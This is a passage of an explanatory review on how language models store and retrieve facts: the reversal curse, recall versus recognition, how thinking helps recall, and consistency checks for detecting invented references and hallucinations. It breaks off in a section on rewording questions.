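In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) taught six chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the same kind of invented facts. They then tested the models with open and multiple-choice questions. For open questions, the models wrote their own answers, and the researchers scored how much of the right answer each response contained. Multiple-choice questions supplied four candidate answers, so chance was 25%. The table shows the range of scores across the six models for questions that gave the description and asked for the name.

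| Order in training | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

In the first row, the models could almost never produce the name but usually recognised it. After correcting for guessing, the multiple-choice scores are about 53–71%. This advantage of recognition over recall is large and has a known cause, unlike the small and uncertain advantages in the trivia tests.

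The second row is stranger because the models answered the open question almost perfectly but did about as well as random guessing when choosing from four names. They didn't recall the name and then look for it among the options, even though they could have.

Lin and colleagues explain both rows by a tendency to start from names. When given a description and four names to choose from, a model recalls what it has stored about each name and looks for a match. This works if the name came before the description in training, but if the description came first, the model recalls nothing useful from the name. To test this, they had models write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. On the invented facts, 70–100% of the facts the models wrote had a name as the subject, depending on the model and the type of question. One model, asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", wrote that it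 was Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, although it had been trained on text giving Uriah Hawthorne as the composer.

The models chose at random when the training sentences put the description first, even though names and descriptions appeared together in those sentences too. Their success with name-first sentences therefore can't be explained by their simply picking the name that had appeared near the description, without knowing how the two were related.

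Training the models for longer on the description-first facts didn't help. Adding practice questions about other invented people improved the scores for those people only. For a user, the simplest precaution is to ask the open question before showing any candidates, because a model that fails to recognise a fact may still be able to recall it.

### Bayes' rule and two ways to score a name

The multiple-choice results don't show how much the direction of a check matters when the candidates stay the same. Seo and Lim (2026) measured this on real parents and children in *Distilling Directional Verification*. They wanted to train small models on larger models' answers, but the larger models rarely produced the right child for a given parent, so Seo and Lim had them score lists of candidate names instead.

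The researchers could score each candidate in two ways. They could prompt the model with "Susana Dosamantes's child is" and take the probability that it continues with the candidate's name. Or they could prompt it with "Paulina Rubio's parent is", using each candidate's name in turn, and take the probability of "Susana Dosamantes". Most models should do better in the second direction, because the researchers had chosen children with their own English Wikipedia articles.

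Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

P(child | parent) = P(parent | child) × P(child) / P(parent)

Here P(child) is the probability of the candidate's name before any parent has come up, and P(parent) is the same for the parent's name. Dividing both sides by P(child) gives

P(child | parent) / P(child) = P(parent | child) / P(parent)

All the candidates are for the same parent, so P(parent) is the same for each of them, and ranking them by the left side gives the same order as ranking them by P(parent | child). If a model's probabilities were consistent, meaning that they all came from one joint distribution over parents and children, the direction of the question would make no difference.

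Dividing by P(child) matters because some names are much more common in text than others. Suppose the name of a parent's real child has a probability of 0.01%, and the name of a pop star on the list has a probability of 0.2%. The parent's name has a probability of 10% after the real child's name and 1% after the star's. Multiplying gives 0.001% for the real child and 0.002% for the star, so the star's uncorrected score is twice as high. Dividing each product by P(child) leaves 10% and 1%, so the real child's corrected score is ten times as high as the star's.

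Real models are not consistent in this way. For example, the singer Paulina Rubio is the daughter of the Mexican actress Susana Dosamantes. The list for Dosamantes had 17 candidates, and Selena Gomez's name was the most probable. Scoring the candidates' names without the correction selected Diego Luna, whose name is more probable than Rubio's. Adding the correction changed the selection to Odiseo Bichir, whose name is less probable than Rubio's. Scoring Dosamantes's name after each candidate's name ranked Rubio first.

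The same thing happened across the data. In one set of 1,390 questions, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored the candidates, and Seo and Lim averaged the scores. Scoring the parent's name picked a correct child 90.7% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the best untuned score in the other direction, which included the correction. The next table groups the questions by how probable the child's name is and omits 44 whose recorded child wasn't on the list.

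| Probability of the child's name | Parent's name scored | Child's name scored | Child's name scored, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 95.1% | 61.7% | 89.8% |
| Middle third | 92.2% | 78.1% | 85.7% |
| Highest third | 93.5% | 82.4% | 57.5% |

The uncorrected scores put children with uncommon names at a disadvantage, and the correction shifts that disadvantage to children with common names. Scoring the parent's name avoids the problem because the words being scored are the same every time.

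These questions favoured the child-to-parent direction, because Seo and Lim had used that direction to find the candidates and had kept only facts that one of the models already recognised in that direction. They therefore ran a fairer test on 512 new questions without this selection. Each list had 64 names, the recorded child and 63 random others. Scoring the parent's name picked the right child 87.9% of the time. The other direction was right 73.4% of the time with the full correction, and 74.6% after they tuned the correction's strength on other questions with known answers. A poor estimate of how common the names are is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

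Shared surnames make the task easier. Simply picking a candidate with the parent's surname gave the right answer 56% of the time on the random lists. But when the parent and child had different surnames, the gap between the two directions widened, with 73% accuracy in the strong direction and 44% in the other, so shared surnames don't explain the strong direction's advantage.

### What the models could and couldn't write

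The four models did far worse at recall. When Seo and Lim had them complete "Susana Dosamantes's child is" and similar sentences for the 512 parents, each model correctly named a child about 1% of the time or less. The format may explain part of the gap, since an unfinished sentence is a poor way to question a model. Choosing from a list of mostly random names is also far easier than recalling a name.

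They therefore also tried a search with no answer inserted. For every parent, three of the models scored all 8,218 children in the collection, and all four then scored the best candidates. This found a correct child for 66% of the parents, compared with 39% when the models scored the children's names with the correction. The search took over four million scores per model in each direction and was possible only because a database had supplied the names.

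Another of their comparisons addresses whether checking is just recalling and comparing. For each candidate, the four models wrote 36 completions of "Paulina Rubio's parent is" and similar sentences, and a candidate got a vote whenever a completion named the right parent. The winner was correct 99% of the time, but only 17% of the questions received any votes, because the models seldom wrote the parent's name even in the strong direction. Choosing the candidate for which the models gave that name the highest probability was still correct 87.9% of the time.

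This is good evidence that a score can reflect knowledge that is missing from the model's answers. Unlike the probe, the score needs only the model's output probabilities. But it only ranks candidates, and a user with a single claim to check has no list to rank. Seo and Lim didn't test whether the same scores could separate true claims from false ones.

### Starting from the famous person

Seo and Lim tested whether models know parents better than they know children, using 1,024 new facts in which the parent was famous and the child had no English Wikipedia article. The table shows how often models picked a right answer with each sentence from 64 names, most of them random. They again applied the correction whenever they scored the candidates' own names.

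| Who is famous | Question asks for | "[Child]'s parent is …" | "[Parent]'s child is …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child | the child | 87.9% | 73.4% |
| The child | the parent | 86.5% | 75.0% |
| The parent | the child | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| The parent | the parent | 80.0% | 88.2% |

The sentence that begins with the famous person always works better, whichever name the question asks for. Seo and Lim suggest that text about well-known people usually makes them the subject of the sentence, so models learn the fact in that order. The two sets of facts also differ in period and in the kinds of names they contain, so fame may not be the only cause.

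The best way to check a claim about two people is thus to start from the better-known one, such as Tom Cruise rather than his mother, or a president rather than an obscure daughter. This rule doesn't help when the two are equally well known or equally obscure, and Seo and Lim leave open how a model could choose the direction by itself.

### One fact or two entries

The inconsistency makes sense if a model stores "A is B" and "B is A" separately. In a multiple-choice question, the model could look up each name and compare the descriptions, picking the right name using only the forward entries. Lin and colleagues see their multiple-choice results as evidence that models grasp that the two statements are equivalent, but their own explanation suggests this simpler account.

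Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models that had overcome the reversal curse. They trained two kinds of model with parts of each sentence masked, so that the models sometimes had to predict the name that came first from the text after it. These models answered 86% and 45% of reverse questions about the invented celebrities, while models trained only to predict the next word answered almost none. When they masked other parts of the sentence but never that name, accuracy fell to 0%.

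Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two states were far apart, though they should have been close together if training had produced a single two-way fact. The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. In one kind of model, it couldn't distinguish this step from a step to an unrelated fact. In the other, it confused the step mainly with steps to other facts about the same person. They conclude that training had added a second entry without joining the two directions. Their classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link might still exist.

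The mathematical models of the curse support the same conclusion. In the model analysed by Jeon and colleagues, masked training makes reverse questions answerable by strengthening the link from B to A, but the link from A to B is a different number.

Separate entries would also explain why checking a fact in the other direction can be useful. Two entries can go wrong independently, although they may share a mistake if the training text contained it in both orders. If both questions drew on one two-way fact, they should succeed or fail together much more often.

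Models trained to predict the next word can partly overcome the curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the training data and raised a 1-billion-parameter model from nearly zero to 50% on reverse questions. This remedy may not carry over easily. When Seo and Lim adapted it for an 8-billion-parameter model and real families, the model correctly answered only about 1% of their reverse questions. Golovneva and colleagues also report large improvements on reverse questions from training on every text a second time with the word order reversed and names left intact.

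### Proposing names and checking them one by one

A model that writes out its thinking can combine the two directions without outside help. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, taught Gemini 2.5 Flash the invented celebrities and then trained it to think before answering. In one example, they asked it for the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model proposed one name after another and recalled what it knew about each: Cassidy Hammond was an architect, Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards, Tyler Oakridge walked on Mars. After more than twenty names it came to Dominic Mullins, recalled that he was the free-diver, and answered correctly.

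Each of these checks went from name to description, the order in which the model had learned the facts. Without thinking, the model failed on such questions even with 16 attempts. With thinking, it did clearly better, but it still got most single attempts wrong and did much worse than when the facts were in the prompt.

Chaudhry and colleagues give two reasons. First, the model can only check names it generates, and here they had to help it by training it to write random names from the collection. In ordinary use, the right person could be anyone. Second, the checks are unreliable. Even in the successful example, the model attributed the mystery series "Celestial Detective" to two different people and credited two archaeologists with unearthing the same ancient city. Each description in the collection belongs to one person, so at least one memory in each pair was false. These mistakes didn't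 affect the answer because neither description mentioned diving, but a false memory that fit the question would have passed the check.

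## Stored but not recalled: the WikiProfile test

In the free-diver example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had stored the right fact but could recall it only by thinking. Calderon and colleagues measured how common this is by testing 13 models on WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models had stored nearly all the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. This suggests that the strongest models have a lot of stored knowledge that a check could find.

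### Ten questions about each fact

The rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Suppose we ask a model which famous band played its first gig there, and it gives the wrong name. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but be unable to recall it from this question. Calderon and colleagues compare missing facts to empty shelves, and stored facts that a model can't recall to lost keys.

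To tell the two apart, they used ten questions about every fact. The table applies their design to the Oasis example.

| Ability | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The model sees the article up to the words "the Boardwalk". It continues the text, or answers a question about where the gig took place. |
| Recall, direct | 2 | Where did Oasis play their first gig? |
| Recall, reverse | 2 | Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? |
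| Recognition | 4 | The four recall questions, each with four possible answers |

The direct question follows the order of the article, which mentions the band before the club. Each recall question comes in two wordings.

The models answered every question eight times, and another model marked the answers. A model passed a question if more than half of its marked answers were right. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two encoding questions without thinking. It counted as recalled only if the model passed all four recall questions. The reasoning is that reproducing a fact once shows that the model has stored it, whereas someone who really knows a fact can answer however we ask.

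A model might pass the encoding test by guessing from clues in the article text. Calderon and colleagues left out facts that seemed easy to guess, and the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, passed for only 14% of the facts, so the answers can't be obvious from the text. But stronger models are better at guessing. Testing them on articles written after their training ended would show how much guessing raises their scores.

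### What the models had stored

The table shows the results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
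| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and still failed on 11–12% with it. The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which most models have probably seen in training, so the figures don't apply to something like the score of a minor basketball game.

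Without thinking, the smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, recalls about 6% of the facts it has stored, while the largest, with 27 billion, recalls about 47%. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the Gemma models that greater size increases what a model stores but doesn't necessarily improve its recall. The largest model does have more stored facts that it can't recall than the smallest.

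The gap between encoding and recall also depends on the scoring. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the article, and its results on different questions are independent. It would pass at least one of the two encoding questions for 99% of the facts, but all four recall questions for only 66%. About a third of the facts would count as stored but not recalled, even though seeing the article made no difference. A model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the real effect is probably smaller.

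Of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it recalled 82.9% when asked the direct question in both wordings, and 74% when asked the reverse question. It recalled about 65% when asked both the direct and the reverse questions. These figures imply the following breakdown, which is approximate because Calderon and colleagues excluded some answers they couldn't mark.

| GPT-5's result without thinking | Share of encoded facts |
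|---|---|
| Recalls the fact in both directions | 65% |
| Recalls it only from the direct question | 18% |
| Recalls it only from the reverse question | 9% |
| Recalls it from neither | 8% |

About half of GPT-5's recall failures are therefore facts that it can recall in the usual direction. Only 8% of the encoded facts can't be recalled from either question.

Of every 100 encoded facts, GPT-5 recalls 83 from the direct question but fails the reverse question on 18 of those 83. Using the reverse question as a check would therefore wrongly reject about 22% of its correct answers. A reverse check would have wrongly rejected about 67% of GPT-4's correct answers about celebrities' parents, although those facts were harder to reverse.

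GPT-5 recalls 65% of the facts in both directions, only slightly more than the 61% expected if success in one direction had nothing to do with success in the other. This fits the earlier evidence that models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries.

### Rare facts and reworded questions

Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known a fact is. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. The difference in recall was much larger. Without thinking, the model recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular pages but only 63.3% of those from rarely viewed ones.

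Earlier research often blamed models' trouble with rare facts on limited storage capacity. That limit now explains only a small part of the problem for the strongest models. In the three smallest Gemma models, however, the gap in recall was no larger than the gap in encoding.

Checking would help most with rare facts that a model has stored but can't recall. These resemble the invented facts that models could check before they could recall them. But Calderon and colleagues compared rare and popular facts only on encoding and recall, so their results don't show whether models recognise the rare ones.

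Rewording a question made much less difference than reversing it. In each pair of wordings, one is close to the article's and the other sounds more like something a user would type. In a question about the Scottish band Love and Money, for example, "three former members of Friends Again" becomes "the three guys from Friends Again". Calderon and colleagues compared the wordings on four pairs of questions for 13 models, with and without thinking, for a total of 104 tests. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of them.

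So there is little reason to expect a paraphrased question to be more reliable than the original. But the tests compared only how many facts the models got right with each wording, so they don't show whether the models got the same facts right. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 facts right with each of two wordings. It may get the same 80 right both times, or the two sets may have as few as 60 in common, in which case the model would get 20 facts right with the paraphrase that it missed with the original question.

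Still, a paraphrase gives the model no new information. A reverse question starts from a different name, and the encoding test adds about a hundred words of the original article. Both changes affected the results far more than rewording did.

### Recognising a band without recalling it

Nearly every model did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when it had to write the answer. When the models chose from four options instead, nine of the 13 did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the link in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

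But multiple choice can't establish this, because one of the options is always right and a model can rule out others. One reverse question is about a band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question rules out Friends Again, since the musicians had already left it. A model that has stored who founded Deacon Blue can rule out that band too, even if it has stored nothing about Paterson.

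The direct version, which asks for the bassist, has the same weakness. Two of the wrong options, James Grant and Stuart Kerr, were members of Friends Again, so anyone who knows that band's line-up can reject both.

The scoring protects well against blind guessing. The researchers shuffled the options to make each letter right in two of the eight attempts, so a model that always chose "A" would fail. A model that picked at random each time would get more than half of its eight answers right only about 3% of the time. But a model that rules out two options and consistently prefers one of the remaining two has a 50% chance of passing, and if it passes one wording, it will probably pass the other.

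Even a model that uses the relevant fact may need it in only one direction if it looks up each option in turn, as the models trained by Lin and colleagues seemed to do. The direct and reverse questions also have different wrong options, musicians in one case and bands in the other. If the bands are easier to tell apart, reverse questions will look easier regardless of how the model stores the fact.

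The paper calls the multiple-choice test verification, but in a later summary Calderon and colleagues more accurately call it recognition. They never showed a model a single answer that might be wrong and asked whether it was true. Showing the four options separately, as Chandak and colleagues did, would test whether models can check reverse facts.

### When people recall what they don't recognise

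People also tend to recognise more than they can recall. Calderon and colleagues compare their results with the feeling of knowing, in which people who can't recall an answer predict that they would recognise it. The researchers don't claim that language models work like human memory.

The human advantage in recognition has exceptions, though. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, the psychologist Endel Tulving describes an experiment in which sixteen people learned 48 pairs of words until they had gone through the whole list perfectly twice. He then tested whether they recognised the second word of each pair. They failed to recognise about 10% of these words, although they had just recalled every one.

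In 1973, Tulving and Donald Thomson reported a more striking version, in which people failed to recognise words that they then recalled. For example, someone who learned the word "cold" next to "ground" may not recognise "cold" on its own but may recall it on seeing "ground". This happens because people store a word together with its context, and a reminder works best if it was part of that context, so the neighbouring word can be a better reminder than the word itself.

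Lin and colleagues saw a similar reversal in models that could recall a name from a description but did no better than chance at picking it from a list. The original article is the best reminder in WikiProfile, just as the neighbouring word was for Tulving's subjects. So whether a proposed answer helps a model depends on how the model learned the fact.

The comparison is limited because the two kinds of recognition differ. Tulving's subjects knew what "cold" meant and had to judge whether it had been on a particular list. A model checking a claim has to judge whether the claim is true, and doesn't need to remember where it read it.

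### Why thinking helps with a one-step fact

Thinking can help a model recall even facts that nobody has to work out, such as where Oasis played their first gig. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts that they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly gives a model access to what it has stored.

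Some of these recoveries may be luck. If a model answers a question correctly about half the time, it may fail in one set of eight attempts and pass in the next, with or without thinking. Thinking also made models lose some facts they had recalled directly, and the recovery figures don't subtract these losses. Calderon and colleagues say this only slightly overstates what the models know. Repeating the test with thinking turned off would show how many facts come back by chance.

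Neither luck nor more varied answers can explain the whole effect. If thinking only made a model's answers more varied, more questions would get at least one right answer in eight attempts, but fewer would get the right answer nearly every time. Both numbers rose in models trained to think. The Gemma models, which Calderon and colleagues only prompted to reason step by step, did fit the pattern expected from variety, answering more questions correctly at least once but less consistently.

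Thinking improved recall most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. But the model had missed more of the rare facts without thinking, and thinking recovered a smaller share of them, about 55% compared with 73% of the missed popular facts. For GPT-5, thinking recovered similar shares of the missed facts on direct and reverse questions, about 70% and 73%. Thinking therefore narrows the gaps between rare and popular facts and between direct and reverse questions, but it isn't especially good at recovering rare facts.

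Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause using three models that can answer with thinking on or off. They asked each question up to 100 times and measured the share of questions that got at least one right answer. Thinking raised this share for every model, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labelled as needing several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, so the gain didn't come just from breaking hard questions into easier parts.

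One cause is extra computation. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token (a small piece of text), so writing more before the answer lets it do more computation to find the fact. To test this separately from the content of the thinking, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length.

This meaningless text raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the simpler EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length mattered. Ordinary thinking raised accuracy to 27.9% and 56.9%, so the filler seems to provide most of the single-attempt improvement. Over many attempts, however, the model found right answers with ordinary thinking that it did not find with the filler.

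The rest of the effect comes from what the model writes. When the researchers asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from its thinking, removed the one that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking off. It again answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

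Gekhman and colleagues call this *factual priming*. On both sets of questions, lists of related facts helped more than filler of the same length, even with thinking off. On EntityQuestions, a short list of facts worked as well as the full thinking text. Priming may also explain why models pass the encoding test so often, since the article supplies related facts before the model has to answer. A model that thinks can write some of those facts itself.

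But those facts may be false. The researchers used a model with web search to check every fact in the thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the answers were right when all the facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

A hard question can cause both false facts and a wrong answer, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts still did worse, but the difference was much smaller. They measured this difference by fitting a line through the results, and random error in such small groups of attempts can tilt the line in the same direction. A more direct test would be to insert a false fact into otherwise correct thinking and see whether the answer changes.

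Discarding any attempt that contained a false fact raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But the related facts were checked with web search, and a closed-book model would have to check them from the same memory that produced them.

### Turning thinking on and turning it up

Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not improve recall of share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. This doesn't contradict the benefit of thinking, because they compared low effort with medium effort rather than thinking with no thinking.

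Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, provide more evidence that these are different comparisons. They made 14 models think for longer on closed-book questions, and most didn't consistently become more accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much, but its accuracy stayed almost the same. Zhao and colleagues note that switching thinking on can still help, but the gains level off with further thinking.

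Two other results suggest that the gains come early. When Zhao and colleagues raised the limit on thinking from 256 to 1,024 tokens, two Gemini 2.5 models gained more than six points on SimpleQA, partly because the lower limit had cut their thinking short. Raising the limit to 2,048 added nothing. In the "Let me think" experiment, more filler helped on SimpleQA Verified up to about 2,000 tokens, and beyond that the benefit shrank.

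The kind of fact probably matters too. Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical argument that thinking can't add information about an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, beyond what the model has already stored. If *I* is the amount of stored information about the answer, in bits, and there are *m* equally likely answers, then however long the model thinks,

error rate ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *m*

If the model has stored nothing about a birthday, *I* is zero and *m* is 365, so the model must be wrong at least 88% of the time. (The bound is loose, since a blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time.) Under this argument, thinking can help when a fact is stored but hard to reach, as is usual for the strongest models in WikiProfile, but it can't be any real help with lottery numbers that a model never learned.

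Share prices and scores may fall between these cases. A model may have stored an exact closing price, but few related facts lead to it the way nine kings lead to the tenth. Researchers would have to test the same scores and prices with thinking off, low and medium to separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the thinking setting.

Longer thinking can also lead to more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its thinking grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The increase came largely from questions that the models had previously declined to answer. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, such questions accounted for 95% of the new mistakes on SimpleQA.

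In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked what year a researcher received an honour. It declined to answer after a little thinking, but with more thinking it went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure it's 2005", made up supporting details, and gave the wrong year. A model that checks its own answer is particularly at risk of this, because it starts with a candidate that it can find reasons to believe.

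Better thinking may also help models more than longer thinking. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models thought better about trivia questions when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for maths or programming. Further training that rewarded correct answers also taught models to use their stored knowledge better.

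## Checking a citation by asking a different question about it

When gpt-oss-20b thought for longer about a year it didn't know, it made up details that supported its guess. Made-up details can also reveal a guess, because a model that has to invent them again in a separate session will often invent different ones. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used this in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* to detect references to nonexistent books and papers. They had a model name a title, asked it several times who wrote it, and compared its answers. The method worked well for GPT-4, but no better than asking it whether the title was real.

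### Two ways to question a title

The researchers asked six models for five references on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for the exact wording found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of these labels by hand, and each agreed with at least 99. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other five models invented between 60% and 77%.

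The direct question is whether the reference exists. The researchers asked the model this ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. The indirect question is who wrote the reference. The model answered it in three separate sessions so that it couldn't copy its earlier answers. The same model then compared the author lists in pairs and estimated their overlap, from 0 to 100%. The average overlap is the score.

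*Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* is a real textbook by Christopher Bishop. GPT-4 gave the same authorship every time, so the title scored 100%.

To illustrate what happens with an invented title, the researchers use "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". Asked directly, the model answers that the paper exists. Asked for the authors, it gives three different lists:

1. Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein
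2. Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai
3. Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff

No name appears twice, so the title scores 0%. If two of the lists had been identical and the third completely different, one of the three pairs would have matched, and the title would have scored 33%. Rao and Yehudayoff did write a textbook called *Communication Complexity and Applications*, and the third answer may come from a memory of that book.

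With the indirect question, GPT-4's real titles scored higher than its invented ones in 87.8% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The best of three wordings of the direct question reached 88.7%. The indirect question worked better for GPT-3, ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, while neither worked well for the two smaller Llama models. Combining the two gave the best results for every model, so each question must detect some invented titles that the other misses.

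These pairs consist of different titles, so the result doesn't conflict with the null result on trivia, where a filter was used to select among answers to the same question.

### Why invented authors vary

A model that has stored who wrote a book will name the same people in nearly every session. If the book doesn't exist, the model has no stored answer and may name anyone who could plausibly have written it. With 20 equally plausible authors, two sessions agree only 5% of the time. A yes/no question leaves much less room for variation. If the title sounds plausible, a model may answer "yes" nine times out of ten even if it has stored nothing about the book.

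More generally, if a model gives its possible answers the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that two sessions agree is

*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

If a model gives 20 answers a probability of 5% each, the chance that two independent samples agree is 20 × 0.05², or 5%. If one answer has a probability of 90%, the chance is at least 81%. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. Agreement is evidence of truth only because models tend to spread their probability over many answers when they don't know the right one.

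Agrawal and colleagues define a hallucination as text with little or no basis in the training data. So the false belief that people use only 10% of their brains wouldn't count as one if the training text presented it as true. A model that had learned this belief would repeat the same figure in every session and so pass the check.

The researchers also argue that if models can recognise references they have invented, the fault may lie partly in how they generate text, not in what they have stored. This is reasonable, but the check mostly detects that a title is unfamiliar. A model could use that to leave out a doubtful reference, but not to name a real paper in its place. Three conflicting lists of authors also don't show which list, if any, is right.

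### Stable inventions and unstable truths

The paper lists the scores of 30 real and 30 invented titles from GPT-4, chosen at random. A user who kept every title that scores at least 50% would keep 21 of the real titles and three of the invented ones. At the same rates, GPT-4's full set of 1,000 titles would shrink to about 372 real and 47 invented, and the share of inventions would fall from 47% to 11%. The user would also lose about 160 real references. The samples are small, so these figures are rough.

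Some invented titles pass the check because they resemble real ones. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. It also made up *Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach*, which scored 100%. A real book has the same title with "Method" in place of "Approach", so GPT-4 may have recalled the right authors and got one word of the title wrong.

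A real title can fail this check because the model hasn't stored its authors or can't recall them. Two of GPT-4's 30 real titles scored 0%, and so did eight of ChatGPT's, including *Handbook of Imaging Materials*. A score of 0% is therefore much weaker evidence that a title is invented when it comes from ChatGPT, the weaker model.

### Rebuilding the question from the answer

Asking for authors works for references, but other kinds of answer need a different question. One option is to hide the original question and have the model work it out from the answer. Yang, Sun and Wan (2023) tried this in *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, using 300 short encyclopedia articles written by ChatGPT, 78 of which contained at least one error. ChatGPT turned each article into a list of requirements that left out the subject's name, then tried to find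 a subject that met them. The article passed if ChatGPT named the original subject and reported a match of more than 90%.

When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly whether each article contained false information, it approved all 300. The reverse check caught 60 of the 78 faulty articles but also rejected 65 of the 222 correct ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that were justified, was 59.1, compared with zero for the direct question. A second version, which turned the article into an ordinary question, scored 52.3. But rejecting every article would have scored 41.3, and the reverse check was slightly less accurate than approving everything, at 72% against 74%.

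Many of the false alarms came from strict matching. For an article on the history of Jordan, for example, ChatGPT answered "Jordan", which counted as a failure. Others may have come from asking for a name given a description, since models often can't recall the name from the description even when they can recall the description from the name.

The check also missed outdated facts. ChatGPT wrote in an article that the National Hockey League had 31 teams, although another had joined in 2021. ChatGPT could still identify the league from the old number, because that number matched what the model had stored. Yang and colleagues consider this a limit of every method that looks for inconsistencies without outside sources.

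*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the question from the model's answer five times and measured how closely the new questions resembled the original. For instance, a model might name the cast of a 1995 film and then have to identify the film from that cast. The paper compared this method with SelfCheckGPT, an earlier one that asks the original question again and checks the answers for contradictions.

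The best results often came from using several models together. When each model rebuilt its own questions, the advantage was small. The table shows how often a wrong answer looked more suspicious than a right one, so chance is 50%.

| Model | Subject | Same question repeated | Question rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Film casts | 78.2% | 81.7% |
| GPT-3 | Books | 68.5% | 70.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Film casts | 82.0% | 82.3% |
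| Llama 2 7B | Books | 78.4% | 76.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | Film casts | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | Books | 75.1% | 77.1% |

GPT-3 judged the repeated answers for all three models, which may have helped the Llama models in the third column. Even so, rebuilding the question added at most 3.5 points, and in one case did worse than repeating the question.

Yehuda and colleagues describe cases in which a model invented an answer and then reconstructed the original question from it, which they call "hallucinating back and forth". A nearly correct answer can also pass the check. If a model lists a film's cast and includes one actor who wasn't in it, it can still identify the film from the other names. A correct answer can fail the check if it fits many questions, because the model may reconstruct the wrong one.

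### Asking the same thing in other words

A smaller change is to reword the question. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write ten equivalent versions of a question, answer each one, and compare the new answers with its original answer. As a baseline, they had it answer the original wording ten times.

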